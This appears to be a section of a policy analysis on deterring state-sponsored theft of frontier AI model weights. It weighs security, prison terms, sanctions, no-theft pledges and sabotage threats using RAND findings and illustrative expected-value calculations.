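Members of Congress have asked the companies for better information. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine companies how they detect Chinese espionage, whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models, and whether they had a policy of reporting threats to the government. At the end of September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other adversaries to reach their weights. He warned that such a theft could erase the American lead in AI with one click, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un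 responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Full answers would be valuable because California's law does not require developers to report most thefts of weights, but the answers would cover only the attempts that the companies noticed. To test a new penalty, the companies would also have to count attempts the same way before and after it took effect.

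### RAND's estimate of who could do it

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five levels by resources, with the best-funded state operations at the top, and had the experts score how feasible each method was for each level. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company can therefore be well defended against criminals and still be vulnerable to theft by a state.

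Each score describes one of the several steps in a theft, usually against an average technology company with basic security, so it doesn't estimate *q*, the chance that the whole theft succeeds. To take invented numbers, an attack that needed four steps would succeed 41% of the time if each step worked 80% of the time, and 6% of the time if each worked half the time. Layers of security that are individually weak can therefore be strong together, although a well-funded attacker can look for another way around each obstacle.

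The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. They disagreed most about the strongest attackers, which is a serious limitation when assessing theft by states. RAND thought the scores might understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Google's observations from early 2026 are newer and more reassuring than RAND's assessment, but they cover only attacks Google detected. As RAND had warned, such evidence tends to miss the most advanced operations, so the two assessments don't really conflict.

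### Weights compared with older secrets

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and no court can be sure of getting it back. Many other secrets can't be recalled either, including the Samsung process that reached CXMT. Weights differ mainly in how soon the thief benefits, because a stolen chip process is worth little without a factory. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens would have cost less than $5,000.

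But running a model for millions of users takes many advanced chips, and American export controls limit how many China can buy. The gain (*G*) is therefore much smaller for a country short of chips, unless it wants the model for a narrow use, such as helping a few hundred analysts or hackers.

The thief may also need less know-how than with older secrets, because a model runs the same way for a thief as for its owner. But the thief does not learn everything the owner knows about building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques that improve AI systems, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights reveal only some of these techniques. A country that stole only weights might have to keep stealing to keep up, as East Germany did. China's strong AI developers could learn more from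 a stolen model than most, just as East Germany gained most from theft in the sectors where it was already close to the frontier.

Weights lose value quickly. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If the value of stolen weights fell at the same rate, a model worth $2 billion at release would be worth $500 million 16 months later. That should make weights less attractive to steal than a manufacturing process that stays useful for decades. But a thief who keeps access to the company's network can take the next model too, and some of UNC6508's intrusions lasted long enough for that.

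Stolen weights are easier to use in secret than a stolen manufacturing process. A company that sells chips or paint made with a stolen process lets its competitors examine the product. A ministry can run a stolen model in its own data centre without showing anyone, which lowers the chance of punishment (*p*). But a company that sold access to the model would risk the owner recognising it, so it would have to give up either the secrecy or much of the income.

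Only a few companies hold frontier weights, which should help defenders because they can keep the weights on a small number of well-guarded servers. A frontier model also takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice or block. But having few targets also lets attackers concentrate their efforts, and the owner has to keep the model online for its customers. RAND points out that a state with an established hacking programme reuses its tools, so another attempt costs far less than building the capability did.

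Weights are probably more tempting to steal than most industrial secrets in the first months after a model's release, and theft for secret government use is harder to punish. But owners have a better chance of protecting weights than Samsung had of protecting a process that an engineer could copy by hand.

### How large the punishment would have to be

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights are worth $2 billion to a state (*G*), that trying to steal them costs the state $20 million (*c*), and that the victim's government has a 30% chance of identifying and punishing the state (*p*). If half of attempts succeed, the state's expected gain after costs is $980 million, and the punishment must cost it about $3.3 billion to deter an attempt. If better security cuts the chance of success to 5%, the expected gain after costs falls to $80 million, and a punishment of about $270 million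 is enough. UMC's $60 million fine in the Micron case is less than 2% of $3.3 billion and more than a fifth of $270 million.

Security and punishment reinforce each other because a government that fails can try again, and each attempt risks punishment. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $400 million in total. Without punishment it still gains $1.6 billion, so security at this level would not deter it alone. But if each attempt carries a 30% chance of punishment, the government is punished six times on average before it succeeds, and each punishment needs to cost it only about $270 million to cancel the gain. With a 50% chance of success, it needs two attempts on average and is usually punished once or not at all, so the punishment has to be much larger.

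A smaller threat is also easier to believe. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, and American officials have withheld them to protect trade talks. Officials are more likely to carry out a threat that would do less harm to both sides.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Punishment needed if 50% of attempts succeed | Punishment needed if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
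| None | $3.3 billion | $270 million |
| Chance of punishment is 5% | $19.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Weights are worth $20 billion | $33.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| An attempt costs $2 million | $3.3 billion | $330 million |
| Weights have lost value and are worth $500 million | $770 million | $17 million |
| Only successful thefts lead to punishment | $6.5 billion | $5.3 billion |

A government that values the weights at $20 billion and has a 5% chance of stealing them is as hard to deter as one that values them at $2 billion and has a 50% chance, because both expect to gain $1 billion from trying. If leaders believe that AI will decide which country dominates the century, they may value the weights even more, and then no realistic punishment would be large enough to deter them.

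In the last row, better security reduces the necessary punishment by less than a fifth, because a thief who fails loses only the resources spent on the attempt. American criminal law punishes individuals for attempts, but a president may be reluctant to sanction another country over a break-in where nothing was stolen. A government that wants its security spending to make its threats more effective should therefore punish serious attempts as well as thefts.

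### Threats against employees and hackers

Long prison terms mainly threaten insiders. No country has measured whether such terms deter the theft of trade secrets, but research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. That should hold for AI engineers too, since they have careers to lose.

AI companies can themselves increase the chance of catching insiders. Anthropic reportedly requires several authorised employees, each with a separate key or credential, to approve access to its most sensitive weights (*America's Endangered AI*, 2026, a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE). A foreign recruiter would then have to win over several people. If each had a 10% chance of reporting the approach (an invented figure), three approaches would expose the plot 27% of the time. Each recruit would also have to worry that another might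 give evidence in exchange for a shorter sentence.

Prison is a weaker threat to someone acting under pressure. The same essay cites reports that Chinese and Russian intelligence services blackmail technology employees. An employee who has already handed something over may be afraid to tell his employer, and a longer prison sentence would make him more afraid. Leniency for people who report early might protect the weights better than longer sentences would.

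There is fairly good evidence that exposing and indicting state hackers does not stop their unit for long. Arrests are rare, and APT1 recovered within months. This should also hold for the theft of weights, because a government can protect its hackers from arrest whatever they steal. The i-Soon files suggest that the contractors who work with them can also tolerate the risk of charges. An indictment over stolen weights would probably be most useful as public evidence to support sanctions on whoever used the model.

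### Sanctions on companies that use a stolen model

The strongest argument for punishment is that it can reach the companies that would profit from the theft. Few companies have the chips, engineers and customers to exploit a frontier model at scale. Those that do often want foreign customers, foreign investors and American components, so sanctions can cost them far more than one model is worth. Suppose a company would earn $500 million from stolen weights and lose $5 billion if sanctioned (again, invented figures). It should refuse the weights if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 10%, even if a government agency stole them and offers them for free. If every such company refused, the weights would also be worth less to the government.

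This argument is persuasive for companies with a lot of foreign business, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has measured how the 2026 PAIPA sanctions affected theft, and the export restrictions on Fujian Jinhua are only one case.

Proof would be harder to find than in the Google case, where Ding had left documents about his plans. A company could keep training a stolen model until it behaved differently, then claim to have developed it itself. Or it could say it had only distilled the American model, which might not count as trade-secret theft. A government agency that used the weights in secret would have no customers or investors to lose.

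Congress has concentrated on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets "improper query-and-copy techniques" (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models, and it grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". PAIPA fits stolen weights better, because weights can qualify as a trade secret.

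### The case for relying on security

A government determined to get a frontier model can endure sanctions, keep its hackers at home and hide what it does with the weights. Security works against all four decision-makers, even if the defender doesn't know who they are. In the basic example, theft is not worthwhile, even without punishment, once fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. The essay on QOSHE proposes binding minimum rules for how AI companies store weights, run training and control insiders' access, similar to those for nuclear security. It would also have companies monitor the data leaving their systems and report incidents to the government.

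Nobody can tell whether the true chance that a theft would succeed is 1% or 10%. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft all invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. If the weights were worth $20 billion, the chance of success would have to fall below 0.1% to deter an attempt.

Good security allows penalties that would otherwise be far too small to deter theft, so the claim that *only* security works is also too strong. If 2% of attempts succeeded in the basic example, theft would still be profitable without punishment, but a penalty of about $67 million would be enough to deter it.

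Thieves who cannot get the weights may instead try to steal the techniques used to train the model. Techniques can leak in a conversation or from a screen, and participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could recruit or exploit employees to get them. Guarding techniques against the strongest attackers might require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would slow the research they protect, and companies might need government help to carry out some of them. Diverting thieves from weights to techniques would still be a partial success for the defender, because a thief with only the techniques has to spend time and computing power training a model.

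### A pledge that inspectors could check

A no-theft agreement is aimed at political leaders, who can order their own hackers to stop. The 2015 agreement is weak evidence that such agreements work, because most of the fall in Chinese hacking came before it.

A pledge might work better for weights than it did for commercial secrets. The 2015 pledge covered theft only for certain purposes, but a new one could ban copying weights for any purpose. Few companies hold frontier weights, so the governments could agree on a list of protected models and on who would investigate a suspected theft. Security firms might do some of the investigating, as FireEye in effect did after 2015.

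Both sides would give up more under such a promise than they did in 2015, because it would also rule out some military espionage. China would probably expect something in return, such as the looser export controls that Xi asked for then. Investigators also could not verify compliance, because they can confirm only the thefts they know about. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. By then, the stolen model may be obsolete and the thief may already have benefited from it.

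In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. A government could use either to complain about stolen weights, but neither is a pledge not to steal them.

### Retaliation and sabotage

The essay on QOSHE also proposes that the US government declare, in law and official policy, that large-scale theft of AI technology is a strategic attack. Such theft would trigger sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecution and, if necessary, cyber operations against the other country's infrastructure. These threats would reach political leaders, who would know the consequences in advance. Tighter controls on chips would also reduce the thief's gain, because a stolen model needs chips to run.

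The essay argues that America's limited response has encouraged further theft. That may be right, but a new declaration would not by itself make the US government more willing to use the sanctions it already has. The essay also does not define "large-scale", so a rival could keep its thefts just below what it thought the threshold was. The existing evidence comes mainly from the threat of sanctions in 2015, and the effect of that threat is hard to separate from the effect of the summit then approaching. That evidence includes no comparable test of cyber retaliation for stolen trade secrets.

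Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government that saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Each side would hold back from seeking dominance because it expected this response. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Their aim is to deter bids for dominance, but a government could similarly threaten any data centre that ran a stolen model. That would reduce the gain from theft as well as adding a punishment.

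Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that states cannot see one another's progress clearly enough to know when to act. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage would be even harder to use against stolen weights than against a model in training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, while a finished model can run on far fewer. It can also run at several sites, and a spare copy fits on a few disks, so the victim would have to find every copy. A policy of sabotage could also encourage theft, because each side would need spies inside the other's AI projects to know when to strike, and some of them would be close enough to copy the weights.
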